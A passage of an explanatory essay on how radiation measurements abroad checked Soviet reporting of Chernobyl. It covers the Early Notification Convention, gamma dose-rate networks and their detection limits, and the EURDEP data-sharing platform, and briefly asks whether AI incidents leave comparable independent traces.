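# Independent radiation monitoring as a check on state accident reports, and whether AI incidents allow anything similar

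## What states must report after a nuclear accident, and what a measurement can add

A serious nuclear accident can spread radioactive material through the air to other countries. A 1986 treaty obliges the state where the accident happens to warn them, and instruments abroad can often detect the release whether or not the warning comes. Both the treaty and much of today's monitoring go back to Chernobyl. Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986, according to Soviet officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Cite Local Officials' Misjudgment* (1986). Another Soviet official, cited in the same newspaper's *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*, said that Moscow had heard of the trouble in less than three hours. The public heard at 9 p.m. on Monday 28 April, almost 68 hours after the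 explosion, when Soviet television news announced in four sentences that a reactor at Chernobyl had been damaged, measures were being taken, victims were receiving aid and a government commission was at work. The statement, printed in full in Schmemann's *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, omitted the time of the accident and any mention of a release.

Sweden had worked out a good part of the rest by early afternoon that Monday. The chronology in the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) starts at about 10 a.m., when Forsmark, a nuclear power station north of Stockholm, reported that its gate monitors had gone off for employees who had walked across open ground. Staff at Forsmark suspected their own plant and evacuated everyone not needed to run it. But the reactor buildings and stacks showed nothing abnormal, and soon Studsvik, a research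 centre 200 km down the coast, also reported raised levels. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran air samplers designed to detect nuclear weapons tests. Its staff analysed a filter just taken in Stockholm and found the products of a reactor accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. They passed on both findings at about 1 p.m., about six hours before the Soviet broadcast, allowing for time zones. Radiation levels at some of Sweden's 25 permanent gamma stations had begun to rise on Sunday 27 April, but the radiation protection institute started to collect the stations' data systematically only on Monday morning, after Forsmark's call.

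The evidence that the Swedes forced the announcement is weaker than the story suggests. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met that same Monday, and the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) translates the working record. Mikhail Gorbachev asks for a quick statement, and several members agree. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, says the Americans will notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, says the cloud reached Vilnius the day before. Nobody in the record mentions Sweden, but the leaders at least expected others to find out, and some of them treated that as a reason not to wait.

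### The duty to report

The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

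Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, sets three conditions for when states must report an accident. The accident must involve a facility or activity on the treaty's list, which covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel, and radioisotopes in medicine, industry and spacecraft. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The accident must also have caused, or be capable of causing, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Nuclear weapons are not on the list, and under article 3, states "may" report accidents outside it but are not required to.

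The phrase about significance sets no threshold of dose, quantity or distance, and no article gives the IAEA or a neighbouring state the task of deciding whether an accident meets it. In practice, the state that had the accident judges from its own data whether it matters to other states. Chernobyl shows how much discretion this leaves. On 28 April Scandinavian officials said the radiation levels were no danger to their people, but soon afterwards the Swedish authorities were telling farmers to keep their cows indoors. A government could have cited the officials' statement to justify silence or the advice to farmers to justify a warning.

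Once the duty applies, the state must notify the affected countries and the IAEA "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, its time and its exact location. It must then promptly report the cause, assumed or established, the quantity and composition of the release as far as practicable, the weather, the results of environmental monitoring and the protective measures under way. Article 5 limits these reports to data "as then available to the notifying State Party". A state that has measured little, or relied on a wrong report from its own plant, can therefore comply in good faith with an incomplete or false account. The IAEA forwards what it receives, and the Convention gives it no power to send inspectors or demand the plant's records.

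Other states have few ways to get a fuller report. An affected state may ask for more information, and the reporting state should answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". If the two disagree about what the treaty requires, they negotiate, and only after a year can either take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. That is too slow to help during an accident, since the Chernobyl cloud reached Sweden in less than two days. A state can also opt out of that procedure when it joins the treaty, as China did, according to the declarations the IAEA publishes.

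Under article 8 of the Convention, a country without nuclear activities that borders on a nuclear state outside the Convention can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. Monitoring thus substitutes for a report that the neighbour does not owe. The Convention makes no such provision for a neighbour that owes a report and fails to send it, though that was the problem in April 1986. In *Remote Sensing for Persistent Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plants*, Bostani Nezhad, Pedersen and Sørensen (2026) start from that gap. They write that the duty to inform "may be neglected" and propose watching the plants by satellite for fire, structural damage and changes in cooling. European Union members are also bound by a 1987 decision that requires them to give notice when they take measures to protect their own populations, and to share their readings.

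### Becquerels, sieverts and the path of a plume

The material that crosses the border is a mixture of radionuclides, unstable forms of elements that give off radiation as they decay. One becquerel is one decay per second. Laboratories report the amount of a radionuclide in air, its activity concentration, in becquerels per cubic metre, and the amount on the ground in becquerels per square metre. The sievert is the unit of dose to a person, weighted for the harm the radiation does. Most automatic stations report the gamma dose rate, which is the number of nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) a person at that spot would receive from gamma rays each hour.

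No single factor converts becquerels into sieverts, because the harm depends on the radionuclide and on whether a person swallows it, breathes it in or stands near it. For a one-year-old child who swallows caesium, the Swedish institute used a factor of 10⁻⁷ sievert per becquerel. At that factor, a limit of 5 millisieverts a year corresponds to 50,000 becquerels a year, or 137 a day. The factor for iodine-131 was twice as high. In 1986 Swedish organisations published some results as activity and others as dose, in old units and new, and the institute listed the resulting confusion among the reasons the public came to distrust the figures.

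Radiation instruments never read zero, because cosmic rays, natural radioactivity in soil and rock, and the detector itself produce a background reading even when there has been no release. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)* (Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2020) explains that rain raises this background by washing the decay products of radon, a natural radioactive gas, out of the air. An instrument can detect a release only if the release raises the reading above background by more than the detection limit, the smallest amount the instrument can reliably tell from background. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, air samplers in Europe picked up radionuclides at concentrations far too low to noticeably change the reading at any dose-rate station.

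The wind carries a release as a plume, and the plume's height matters as much as its direction. On the evening of 28 April 1986, a Swedish helicopter crew found the cloud over the Baltic between 200 and 1,000 metres up, densest at around 700. Some of the material settles out of dry air, but rain brings down far more. *Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, describes how rain that night washed the Baltic cloud out over the area south of Gävle, a town on the coast north of Stockholm. Readings from this one release varied widely within Sweden. The dose rate around Gävle at first rose to about a hundred times normal, while the largest rise at any permanent gamma station was tenfold, at Umeå in the north, and some stations showed no increase.

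The radioactive isotopes in fallout decay at different rates. Tellurium-132 has a half-life of 3.25 days, iodine-131 eight days and caesium-137 thirty years. Six weeks after the accident, caesium dominated the deposit on Swedish ground, with more than 85,000 becquerels per square metre in the worst areas. Almost all of the dose to Swedes came from this deposit rather than the passing cloud.

### What a measurement can establish

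A measurement can detect a release, identify its contents, locate its source, attribute it to someone, and quantify it. People often mean several of these at once when they speak of "detecting" an accident. The Swedish results of 1986 were good on some of them and poor on others.

Detection means only that radiation is above background. The gate monitors at Forsmark showed no more than this, so the staff spent the morning looking for a leak at their own plant.

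Analysts identify a release by working out which radionuclides are present and in what proportions. Defence researchers in Stockholm concluded from several such ratios that the source was a reactor accident, and Jensen and Lindhe add that this excluded a bomb. Caesium-134 builds up slowly in fuel that sits in a reactor for months, while a nuclear explosion makes almost none, so its ratio to caesium-137 can help tell the two apart. A filter exposed near Stockholm from 28 to 30 April held about half as much caesium-134 as caesium-137. Identification also corrected an early error. On the Monday evening Schmemann reported a belief that all of the material over Scandinavia was xenon and krypton, two fairly harmless gases, but the first Swedish filters held around 40 radionuclides, including iodine and caesium.

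Locating the source takes weather data. Each morning the Swedish weather service calculated the path air had taken to Stockholm, and on 28 April that path ruled out every Swedish reactor. It left five Soviet sites: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. Suspicion first fell, wrongly, on Ignalina in Lithuania because it was by far the closest to Sweden. Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the service who traced the air back with a research model, recalled in the Kyiv Post that he began to doubt his calculation when the Soviet Union did not confirm it.

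The Swedes had evidence of a reactor accident and a short list of possible sites, but their instruments did not identify the plant. Moscow named Chernobyl. That afternoon, Swedish air force jets were still taking samples at altitudes up to 12 km, partly to rule out a reactor-powered satellite falling back to earth. Because every site on the list belonged to the Soviet Union, the Swedes could safely accuse the Soviet state before they could accuse any particular plant. They could have said much less if the list had covered two or three countries.

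Quantities were the hardest thing to establish. Two publications by staff of the same institute gave different totals even for the iodine-131 in Stockholm's air, which the researchers had measured directly. Both started from a peak of 10 or 11 becquerels per cubic metre on the filter, which had missed much of the iodine because it passed through as gas. One multiplied the peak by about three, for a total of 30, and the other gave a total of around 50. The source term (what was released, how much, where and over what time) is harder still to determine. Estimating it requires readings from many places and an atmospheric transport model, which is a computer model that uses weather data to follow released material forwards or a measured sample backwards.

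Whether a measurement can corroborate or contradict an official account depends as much on the account as on the measurement. That Monday, a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies, and all of them said they had no explanation for the radiation over Scandinavia. The filter from Stockholm contradicted any suggestion that nothing had happened. The short statement issued that evening was consistent with the readings, but it contained no figures to check against them. A reading that shows no increase in radiation is weaker evidence than one that shows an increase. If Sweden had had only the gamma stations where the level never rose, it would have had no grounds for doubting Moscow.

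### Independent of whom

An independent measurement is one that the party responsible for the event can neither prevent nor alter. This definition doesn't specify who the responsible party is, and for Chernobyl there are three possible answers.

A government that relies on the plant operator for readings can pass on a false report without knowing it, so independent measurements matter first to the state itself. Ryzhkov told the Politburo that the information on the Saturday had been "more or less calm", and that the situation proved to be worse after two senior officials flew to the site. Soviet officials later blamed local experts for misjudging the severity of the accident.

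The Swedish instruments were independent of the releasing state, so Moscow could not switch off the gate monitors at Forsmark or change the filter in Stockholm. The monitors had been installed to check Forsmark's own staff and the air samplers to detect bomb tests, rather than to watch Soviet power stations. But nearly all of these instruments belonged to governments or to companies that governments license, and a foreign government can also withhold a reading. On 28 April, staff at a state weather station in Mikołajki, north-eastern Poland, detected the cloud and at once told their headquarters and the national radiation laboratory. According to Polskie Radio, the Polish authorities did not inform the public for many hours. Finland had found high concentrations of radioactivity on the Sunday, according to a Swedish official cited in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*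 (Christensen, 1986), yet Forsmark was still searching its own buildings on Monday morning.

Only instruments held by universities, associations or private citizens are independent of every government, and there were few of these in 1986. People also want them in countries where the authorities are open. The Swedish institute published information as it came in and took up to 2,000 calls a day, but concluded that its openness had not always made people believe it more.

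AI developers are in a position somewhat like that of the state with the damaged reactor. Some now have a legal duty to report serious incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. The developer holds most of the records of what the system did. Does an incident also leave traces that the developer cannot prevent or alter, and could outsiders use them to check the developer's report?

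## Gamma dose-rate networks

In 1986 some of Sweden's gamma stations registered the Chernobyl cloud the day before anyone began to collect their data systematically. Modern networks remove most of that delay because their stations transmit readings automatically and trigger an alarm when the level rises. Germany's network, for example, has about 1,700 stations, according to *The ODL measuring network*, which its operator, the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), last updated in February 2025. It had roughly 1,800 when *The German Dose Rate Monitoring Network and Implemented Data Harmonization Techniques* (Stöhlker, Bleher and colleagues, 2018) described how the system works.

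### From the tube to the duty officer

Each German station has two Geiger-Müller tubes one metre above the grass. Each tube holds gas under high voltage. When a gamma ray knocks electrons loose inside the tube, they set off a discharge through the gas, which the electronics count as one pulse. Weak and strong rays produce the same pulse, so the count shows how much radiation there is but not which radionuclide it comes from. The more sensitive tube gives about 962 pulses a minute for every microsievert (1,000 nanosieverts) per hour, and the other gives about one. At normal levels, the less sensitive tube would register a ray from its surroundings only about every ten minutes, but it still works at 5 sieverts per hour, where an hour's exposure is often fatal.

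Pulses are converted into a dose rate by subtracting those the tube itself produces and dividing the rest by a calibration factor. Suppose the sensitive tube registers 93 pulses in a minute, about 16 of which come from the tube itself. The other 77, divided by 0.962 pulses per minute for each nanosievert per hour, give 80 nanosieverts per hour, a typical German background. BfS measures the tube's own pulse rate in a lead chamber for every probe because it varies a lot. Among 1,150 tubes, it ranged from the equivalent of 10 to 50 nanosieverts per hour. The stations send raw counts and a central computer does the conversion, so staff can correct a calibration factor without updating the station.

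The electronics count the pulses every ten seconds, and the data logger, a small computer in a nearby building, adds six counts to make a one-minute value. The short interval helps to expose faults. A nearby lightning strike produces many pulses in a single interval, so the six counts differ sharply and the logger flags that minute for a person to inspect. The logger also records how many pulses follow another within two milliseconds. A share above about 2% suggests that the gas in the tube is ageing or that wind is shaking the tube.

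Every minute the logger also recalculates the alarm threshold for its own site. It takes the last 1,000 one-minute values, about 17 hours of data, and calculates their mean and standard deviation (the typical scatter around the mean). It discards values more than two standard deviations from the mean and recalculates, repeating this until none fall outside that range. The threshold is the mean plus six of the resulting standard deviations. Stöhlker and colleagues put it at about 110 nanosieverts per hour for a station with a background of 80. Because the threshold follows recent readings, it drops when snow lowers them, and the station stays sensitive. However, a radiation level that rose slowly enough could raise the threshold too.

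If readings stay above the threshold for more than three minutes, the logger sends its data immediately, then every ten minutes for at least two hours. The system phones the duty officer only when two stations less than 30 km apart show a rise within the same hour. The officer then has an hour to find the cause. In an emergency, BfS can collect data from all stations every ten minutes and track a radioactive cloud in near real time.

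Ordinary readings arrive more slowly. In 2018 BfS collected them every six hours, but its *Monitoring of the ambient gamma dose rate*, updated in April 2024, gives the usual interval as an hour. The public website shows hourly averages before anyone has checked them. Staff later examine suspicious values and remove any that fail the check.

Britain has far fewer instruments. *Ambient gamma radiation dose rates across the UK* (2024), a dataset from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), contains hourly readings from 96 fixed and mobile monitors. If they were spaced evenly across the country, they would be about 50 km apart. Annual doses in the dataset range from about 0.5 to 1.0 millisieverts, or 57 to 114 nanosieverts per hour, similar to most of Germany. But the department handles odd readings differently. It prints high values in red and investigates them, and if it finds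 no fault, it leaves them in the database, usually without an explanation. Unexplained high readings are awkward for a government that wants to reassure people, but keeping them lets others re-examine what the instruments registered. According to DESNZ's *Radioactive incident monitoring* (2013, since updated), the department is upgrading the network in phases from January 2025, starting with the oldest parts and working on one part at a time so that the rest keeps running.

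The Dutch network described in *The national radioactivity monitoring network* also required a rise at more than one station. When a station crossed its threshold, a regional computer called all the neighbouring stations to check whether their readings had also risen. Both the German and the Dutch procedures assume that a serious accident affects at least two stations. A small leak next to a single station would fail that test, although the German logger would still send the data to the central database. Not every network uses Geiger-Müller tubes. The Basque Country in Spain equipped its stations in 2001 with proportional counters, another kind of gas-filled tube, and *A Study of Dose Rate Probes for the País Vasco Environmental Radioactivity* reports that it is now replacing them as they age.

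### Where the stations stand

Governments place their stations according to the threat they have in mind. Sangiorgi and colleagues distinguish four patterns in Europe: an even grid over the whole country, a line along the borders, rings around nuclear plants, and clusters near the largest populations. Many countries combine these patterns.

An even grid suits releases in unexpected places, such as an accident during transport or a reactor-powered satellite falling to earth. Germany's basic grid has a station about every 20 km. Covering the country at that spacing takes around 900 stations, so close to half of the 1,700 must be in the denser areas that BfS maintains within 100 km of nuclear installations. The grid alone can miss a plume close to its source, where the plume may be only a kilometre or two wide and can pass between stations.

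Countries that have no nuclear installations and worry only about their neighbours often place their stations along the border. These stations will not detect a release inside the country, such as one from a hospital source, and they can miss a cloud that crosses high up. A caesium-137 gamma ray travels about 100 m through air, on average, before it hits something, and the Swedish helicopter crew found the 1986 cloud densest at around 700 m. Border stations under such a cloud would register little, and rain could then bring the material down far inland.

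Rings of probes around nuclear plants give the earliest and strongest signal of an accident there, but no signal of one elsewhere. They are also the most likely to belong to the plant's own state, which limits their value to anyone who doubts that state's account. In Germany the federal states run additional probes within 25 km of nuclear power stations and exchange the data with BfS. A country checking on its neighbour can use the part of the ring that lies on its own side of the border. BfS has a pair of probes on German soil facing the Swiss nuclear power station at Leibstadt, and neither the operator nor the Swiss government can switch them off. BfS's brochure *Das deutsche Messnetz für Radioaktivität* (2013) explains that Germany would need emergency monitoring even after its planned exit from nuclear power in 2022, because an accident could happen in a neighbouring country.

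Stations near cities measure the dose to the greatest number of people, but they miss farmland, where fallout gets into grass and milk. Cities are also poor places to measure fallout because rain washes it off asphalt and into drains, so a probe above a paved yard can seriously underestimate what fell. BfS therefore looks for flat, open grass with no building within 20 m, and avoids sewage works, where radioactive material can collect. In its tests during rain, a probe fixed to a wall registered half the rise of one in an open field, and a probe 3 m from a building registered about two thirds.

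Good sites are expensive. A German station cost about €4,500, including about €3,000 for installation, mostly for the cable trench. Some other operators save money by putting probes on walls and roofs. These probes may give lower readings than a nearby station across the border for reasons unrelated to the release, which matters when countries pool their data.

### Rain, snow and a moving background

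Background radiation varies from place to place and from hour to hour. In Germany it ranges from about 50 to 180 nanosieverts per hour. Cosmic rays contribute roughly 40 nanosieverts per hour to the reading on a BfS tube at sea level and about 57 at 1,000 m. The rest comes mainly from uranium, thorium and potassium in the ground, with more from granite than from limestone. These contributions are nearly constant at any one station, but snow can block the radiation from the ground, sometimes completely, and wet soil lowers the reading by up to 10 nanosieverts per hour.

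Rain causes the sharpest changes, through the decay products of radon, which are radioactive forms of lead and bismuth that cling to dust. While airborne, they add little to the reading. Ordinary outdoor air in Germany, at about 10 becquerels of radon per cubic metre, contributes 2.5 nanosieverts per hour. Rain gathers them from a deep layer of air and leaves them on the ground around the probe, where they can raise the reading by as much as 150 nanosieverts per hour. BfS's public pages describe increases to about twice the natural level. *Aufbau und Betrieb des deutschen ODL Messnetzes*, a set of slides by Luff from the same office, gives a factor of up to five. Luff lists that factor under radiation from the ground, and if it applies only to the ground's share, it is roughly consistent with a rise of 150 nanosieverts per hour.

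Analysts calculate a net dose rate by subtracting the median of a station's last seven days of readings from the current reading. This removes the steady background from cosmic rays, local geology and the tube's own pulses, and leaves only recent changes. They use the median because a few hours of rain hardly affect it, but it does follow a lasting change. If a release contaminated the ground and the level stayed up, within four days more than half of the seven-day window would fall after the release, and the net dose rate would drop back towards zero while the ground was still contaminated. Analysts would then need to look at the total reading instead.

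Subtraction does not remove the rain peaks, which set off the alarm about 70 times a year, according to the 2013 brochure. The lead and bismuth have half-lives of 20 to 30 minutes, so the reading drops soon after a shower ends, whereas fallout from a reactor would keep it up for days or longer. The duty officer can also compare the map with weather radar, which the automatic alarm does not use. Neither clue is conclusive while it is still raining, when dismissing an alarm is riskiest because rain brings down most fallout.

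At about 20 stations near nuclear installations, BfS has added probes that identify radionuclides. Each probe uses a lanthanum bromide crystal to measure the energy of each gamma ray, which differs from one radionuclide to another, and delivers a spectrum every ten minutes. The spectra show whether a rise comes from iodine or caesium or from bismuth produced by radon decay, even when the rise is small.

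### The smallest rise a station can detect

Pulses arrive at random, so counts vary from minute to minute even when the radiation level is constant. If a tube registers N pulses on average in some period, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of √N. Luff's slides reproduce a record that a station sent in February 2007, with a long-term mean of 118.3 pulses a minute. The logger measured a standard deviation of 10.8, close to the expected √118.3, or 10.9. One minute in the record has 142 pulses, 20% above the mean, which isn't evidence of higher radiation because chance produces a deviation that large about once an hour.

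Counting for longer reduces the random scatter in a reading, so a station can detect smaller rises. For a station with a background of 80 nanosieverts per hour and about 100 pulses a minute, the scatter and the smallest detectable rise are as follows.

| Counting time | Expected pulses | Standard deviation, pulses | Standard deviation, nSv/h | Smallest detectable rise, nSv/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
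| 1 minute | 100 | 10 | 10.4 | 34 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 32 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 6,000 | 77 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 day | 144,000 | 379 | 0.27 | 0.9 |

The last column is 3.3 times the one before it. A common convention sets the decision line 1.65 standard deviations above background, so that random variation alone crosses it 5% of the time. A real rise must be another 1.65 standard deviations higher, 3.3 in total, to cross the line 95% of the time. This is the simplest form of the detection limit, for a station whose background is accurately known.

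A false-alarm rate of 5% is fine for one laboratory measurement but too high for a network of 1,700 stations, where it would produce 85 false alarms every hour. Stöhlker and colleagues give an alarm level of 30 nanosieverts per hour above background, which is about three standard deviations of a one-minute count. Six standard deviations would be about 60 nanosieverts per hour. The working threshold is probably lower because discarding outliers also removes ordinary high and low minutes, which shrinks the standard deviation. Even with the 30-nanosievert threshold, single minutes would trigger alarms by chance several thousand times a day across the country. Requiring the reading to stay high for more than three minutes eliminates nearly all of these.

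Changes in the background limit how small a release a station can detect, even though the table suggests that longer averaging would reveal ever smaller ones. Soil moisture shifts the background by up to 10 nanosieverts per hour, radon in the air by up to another 10, and temperature can change a probe's reading by a few more. Even a daily average accurate to a fraction of a nanosievert per hour cannot show whether a rise of 3 came from a reactor or a dry week. In practice, a single station cannot attribute a rise much below 10 to a release without other evidence. Caesium-137 from past fallout still adds up to 2 nanosieverts per hour at most German sites, and BfS knows this only because its staff take germanium spectrometers to the sites, which identify the caesium by the energy of its gamma rays.

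### Why a thin cloud does not register

In autumn 2017, air samplers across Europe detected ruthenium-106. A concentration of 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre is high for a radionuclide that has travelled across several countries, but it is far too low for a dose-rate station to detect.

Ruthenium-106 emits practically no gamma rays. It decays, with a half-life of about a year, into rhodium-106, which decays in turn within a minute or so and does emit them. Air that contains the one therefore contains the same activity of the other. Bellamy, Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *External Exposure to Radionuclides in Air, Water and Soil*, a guidance report of the US Environmental Protection Agency, tabulate the dose rate to an adult surrounded by contaminated air. For each becquerel per cubic metre the figure is 2.63 × 10⁻²² sieverts per second for ruthenium-106 and 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁴ for rhodium-106,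 so the ruthenium's own contribution is negligible. At 0.1 becquerels per cubic metre:

0.1 × 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ sieverts per second

1.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 3,600 = 3.8 × 10⁻¹² sieverts per hour, or 0.0038 nanosieverts per hour

Stations report a slightly different dose quantity from the one in the table, and real clouds are not uniform, but correcting for these differences would barely change the result. It is about a twenty-thousandth of normal background and about 350 times smaller than the random variation in a one-hour count. By the arithmetic of the table above, a Geiger-Müller tube would have to count for about 150 years to detect it, even if the background never changed. To raise the reading by the 30 nanosieverts per hour that sets off a German alarm, the air would have to hold nearly 800 becquerels of ruthenium-106 per cubic metre, 8,000 times the concentration used in this calculation.

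The same table helps explain Sweden's 1986 readings. The iodine-131 in Stockholm's air peaked at 30 to 50 becquerels per cubic metre, depending on the correction used. At 1.68 × 10⁻¹⁴ sieverts per second for each becquerel per cubic metre, that is only 2 to 3 nanosieverts per hour. Other radionuclides in the cloud added to this, but the hundredfold rise around Gävle came from material that rain had deposited on the ground. Dose-rate stations detect fallout on the ground much better than a passing cloud, and a plume that passes in dry weather can have little effect on stations that would have reacted strongly in rain.

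These networks therefore detect a serious accident nearby, or a very large one further off if enough material reaches the ground. They miss small releases beyond the nearest few stations, and large ones once the wind has diluted them. In 2011 the BfS dose-rate network did not register the material from Fukushima, and BfS needed trace-analysis equipment at its station on Schauinsland, a mountain near Freiburg, to find it. A Geiger-Müller tube could also stay at its normal level during a plutonium release nearby. Plutonium-239 emits so little gamma radiation that, by the coefficients of Bellamy and colleagues, a becquerel of it in the air contributes several thousand times less to the dose rate than a becquerel of caesium-137 with its decay product.

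## EURDEP: how European countries share their readings

A national network measures only the radiation that reaches its own stations. Following a plume across Europe, or comparing one government's readings with its neighbours', requires data from many networks. The European Commission brings these data together through the European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP), which its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), runs from Ispra in northern Italy.

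EURDEP started in 1994 with six countries e-mailing readings from about 300 stations once a week, each in its own format. De Cort, de Vries and colleagues (2011), in *International data and information exchange in Europe*, counted 35 European countries and some 4,400 gamma stations. By 2019 Sangiorgi and colleagues had listed 40 networks with about 5,500 stations: 38 European national networks, Canada's and the JRC's own. The EURDEP website gave the same number of stations in August 2026.

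### What the law requires

The legal basis for EURDEP is older than the platform. Governments agreed the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987* (1987), usually known as 87/600/Euratom, in response to Chernobyl. It applies when a member state decides on widespread measures to protect the public, either because of an accident on its own territory or because it has detected radiation, at home or abroad, that is likely to harm its people. The state must then notify the Commission and the countries likely to be affected, and send them the information it has, including the results of its environmental monitoring.

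Under the Early Notification Convention, the state that had the accident judges whether the release matters to other states. The Decision requires a government that protects its own citizens to notify others even if it believes its neighbours are safe. But a government that hopes to hide an accident has a reason to delay protective measures, because the Decision does not oblige it to tell anyone until it decides on them.

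The clause in Article 4 is the most useful for checking an official account. Once a member state has received a notification, it must report the radiation levels that its own facilities measure, and the Commission forwards these to all the other members. The country with the accident is therefore no longer the only source of data about it. However, the notifying state may leave out information that would jeopardise national security, and it may supply information in confidence, which restricts its use. The Decision does not require states to make monitoring data public, although Sangiorgi and colleagues write that it does. It only obliges a state to tell the others how it is informing its public.

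The Decision does not mention EURDEP, which the Commission set up seven years later as a voluntary project. EU countries now officially meet their Article 4 duty by sending data through the platform, and Sangiorgi and colleagues describe participation as mandatory for them. Countries outside the EU take part voluntarily, in most cases under a memorandum with the Commission. De Cort and colleagues mention a "gentlemen's agreement" that these countries will keep sending data in an emergency, and send it more often, but no court could enforce it. Britain was among the first twelve participants, but UK legislation now marks the Decision as revoked, so it no longer obliges Britain to send anything.

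Marc De Cort, one of Sangiorgi's co-authors, listed the participants by year of joining in slides from March 2018. Those outside the EU included Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, Russia, Türkiye, Serbia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Ukraine, with Georgia, Canada and Hong Kong among the newest. A country that has joined may no longer send data. The Joint Research Centre's *EXTRA-EURDEP WB Press Release* (2025) reported that three of the six Western Balkan partners were connected and a fourth soon would be. De Cort's 2018 list already had Serbia, North Macedonia, Montenegro and apparently Bosnia and Herzegovina, so at least one of them seems to have dropped out in between. Anyone who wants to rely on readings from outside the EU has to check the map that day to see which countries are reporting.

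### From the station to the map

Each station sends its readings to a national data centre (BfS in Germany), which writes them into a common format. In the data that the JRC released for autumn 2017, each gamma record holds a country code, a station identifier, the coordinates, the start and end of the measurement, and the dose rate in nanosieverts per hour. The current generation of the format dates from 2002, according to the European Commission's *EUropean Radiological Data Exchange Platform* (2019). Some countries also use it to exchange data internally or with a neighbour, so joining EURDEP takes them little extra work.

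Three central nodes then collect the files from all the national servers: the JRC in Ispra, BfS in Freiburg and the Commission's energy department in Luxembourg. Each node holds all the files and makes them available to every participant, so the exchange continues if one node fails. The Ispra node also checks the data, loads them into a database and supplies the maps.

Each country must send data at least once a day in routine operation and at least every two hours in an emergency. More and more countries send data hourly at all times, and most readings arrive within two hours of the measurement. In a 30 km/h wind, a plume travels about 60 km in two hours. A country several hundred kilometres downwind could therefore watch the plume approach on its neighbours' stations for most of a day, as long as the plume raised the dose rate on the ground.

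Only some users have unlimited access to the readings, through a restricted expert map that lets them download time series. These users are the data providers, government and international bodies that deal with emergencies, and some researchers approved by the authorities. A country that sends its own readings gets full access to everyone else's, which gives governments outside the EU a good reason to join even though they have no obligation to.

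The public map divides Europe into hexagons and shows the average and maximum readings over the last 24 hours for the stations in each. Suppose a hexagon holds one station, where the level doubles from a background of 80 nanosieverts per hour to 160 for three hours. The map would show an average of 90 and a maximum of 160, but a reader could not tell when the rise came, how long it lasted or whether it was raining. An Advanced Map on the same website shows hourly averages going back up to 35 days. De Cort's 2018 slides also mention a "country imposed delay" on the public site, which allowed a government to hold back its readings from the public while other governments already had them.

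### Why a cluster of high readings is not yet evidence

The format has a field that marks each value as non-verified, verified or non-plausible. Providers can send readings before checking them and change the label afterwards, so other countries get the data with as little delay as possible. Some providers later mark good values as verified. Others leave everything as non-verified and only correct or delete the values that fail their checks. A non-verified reading from last year may therefore have passed a check or never been checked.

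Countries can overwrite their readings because some peaks are false, but this also lets a government change or delete its own readings after an accident. According to De Cort's slides, participants can also download the datasets as each country first submitted them. This offers some protection, because another government that kept its copy could show what had changed.

Germany's system phones its duty officer when readings at two nearby stations rise within an hour. The EURDEP website, however, warns users that elevated levels, even at several neighbouring stations, "CANNOT alone be taken as an indication" of a real increase in radioactivity. This is because neighbouring stations tend to show false rises together. If five stations each had an independent 1% chance of a false rise in any given hour, all five would show one in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But a single shower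 can raise the readings at all five, and a software error or a round of calibration at a national centre can affect a whole network.

A cluster that spans a border is more convincing, because two operators with different equipment are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. But rain also crosses borders, so analysts need weather data too. In February 2019, sixteen countries were sending weather readings from their stations through EURDEP. Germany, which has the densest network described so far, and France were not among them.

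### No alarm, and a duty to ask first

Under its own terms, EURDEP has no alerting function. Official warnings go through a separate system, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE). A country that decides on protective measures sends an ECURIE message to the Commission, which authenticates it and forwards it to contact points on duty day and night. EURDEP can automatically notify participants of a high reading, but these notices are optional and have no official standing.

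The website's terms also forbid any action on the data "without prior consultation with the data providers". This is sensible for most high readings, since the provider is the one who can find the cause, but it works badly when the provider belongs to the government whose account is in doubt. If the stations around a power plant show a rise and the national authority attributes it to calibration work, outsiders cannot disprove that from the same stations. They have to check stations in neighbouring countries and consult those countries instead, whose governments have less reason to hide a release that was not theirs.

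EURDEP is therefore useful as a check mainly when a release crosses a border and raises the dose rate there. Those readings are independent of the state responsible, though not of governments. Fallout that stays inside one country appears only on that country's own stations. The terms do not prevent a government from acting on its own network's readings. Under the Decision, a state that detects dangerous levels can take protective measures and must then notify the others, even if the country where the accident happened has said nothing.

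Copyright also restricts people outside government. The data belong to the provider, and nobody may use them for other purposes, including research, without its written agreement. Read literally, these terms mean that a scientist who wanted to publish a country's readings to contradict its authorities would need those authorities' permission. For some events, such as the ruthenium-106 detected in 2017, the JRC has avoided this problem by publishing complete datasets that anyone can download.

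### The shortage of air data

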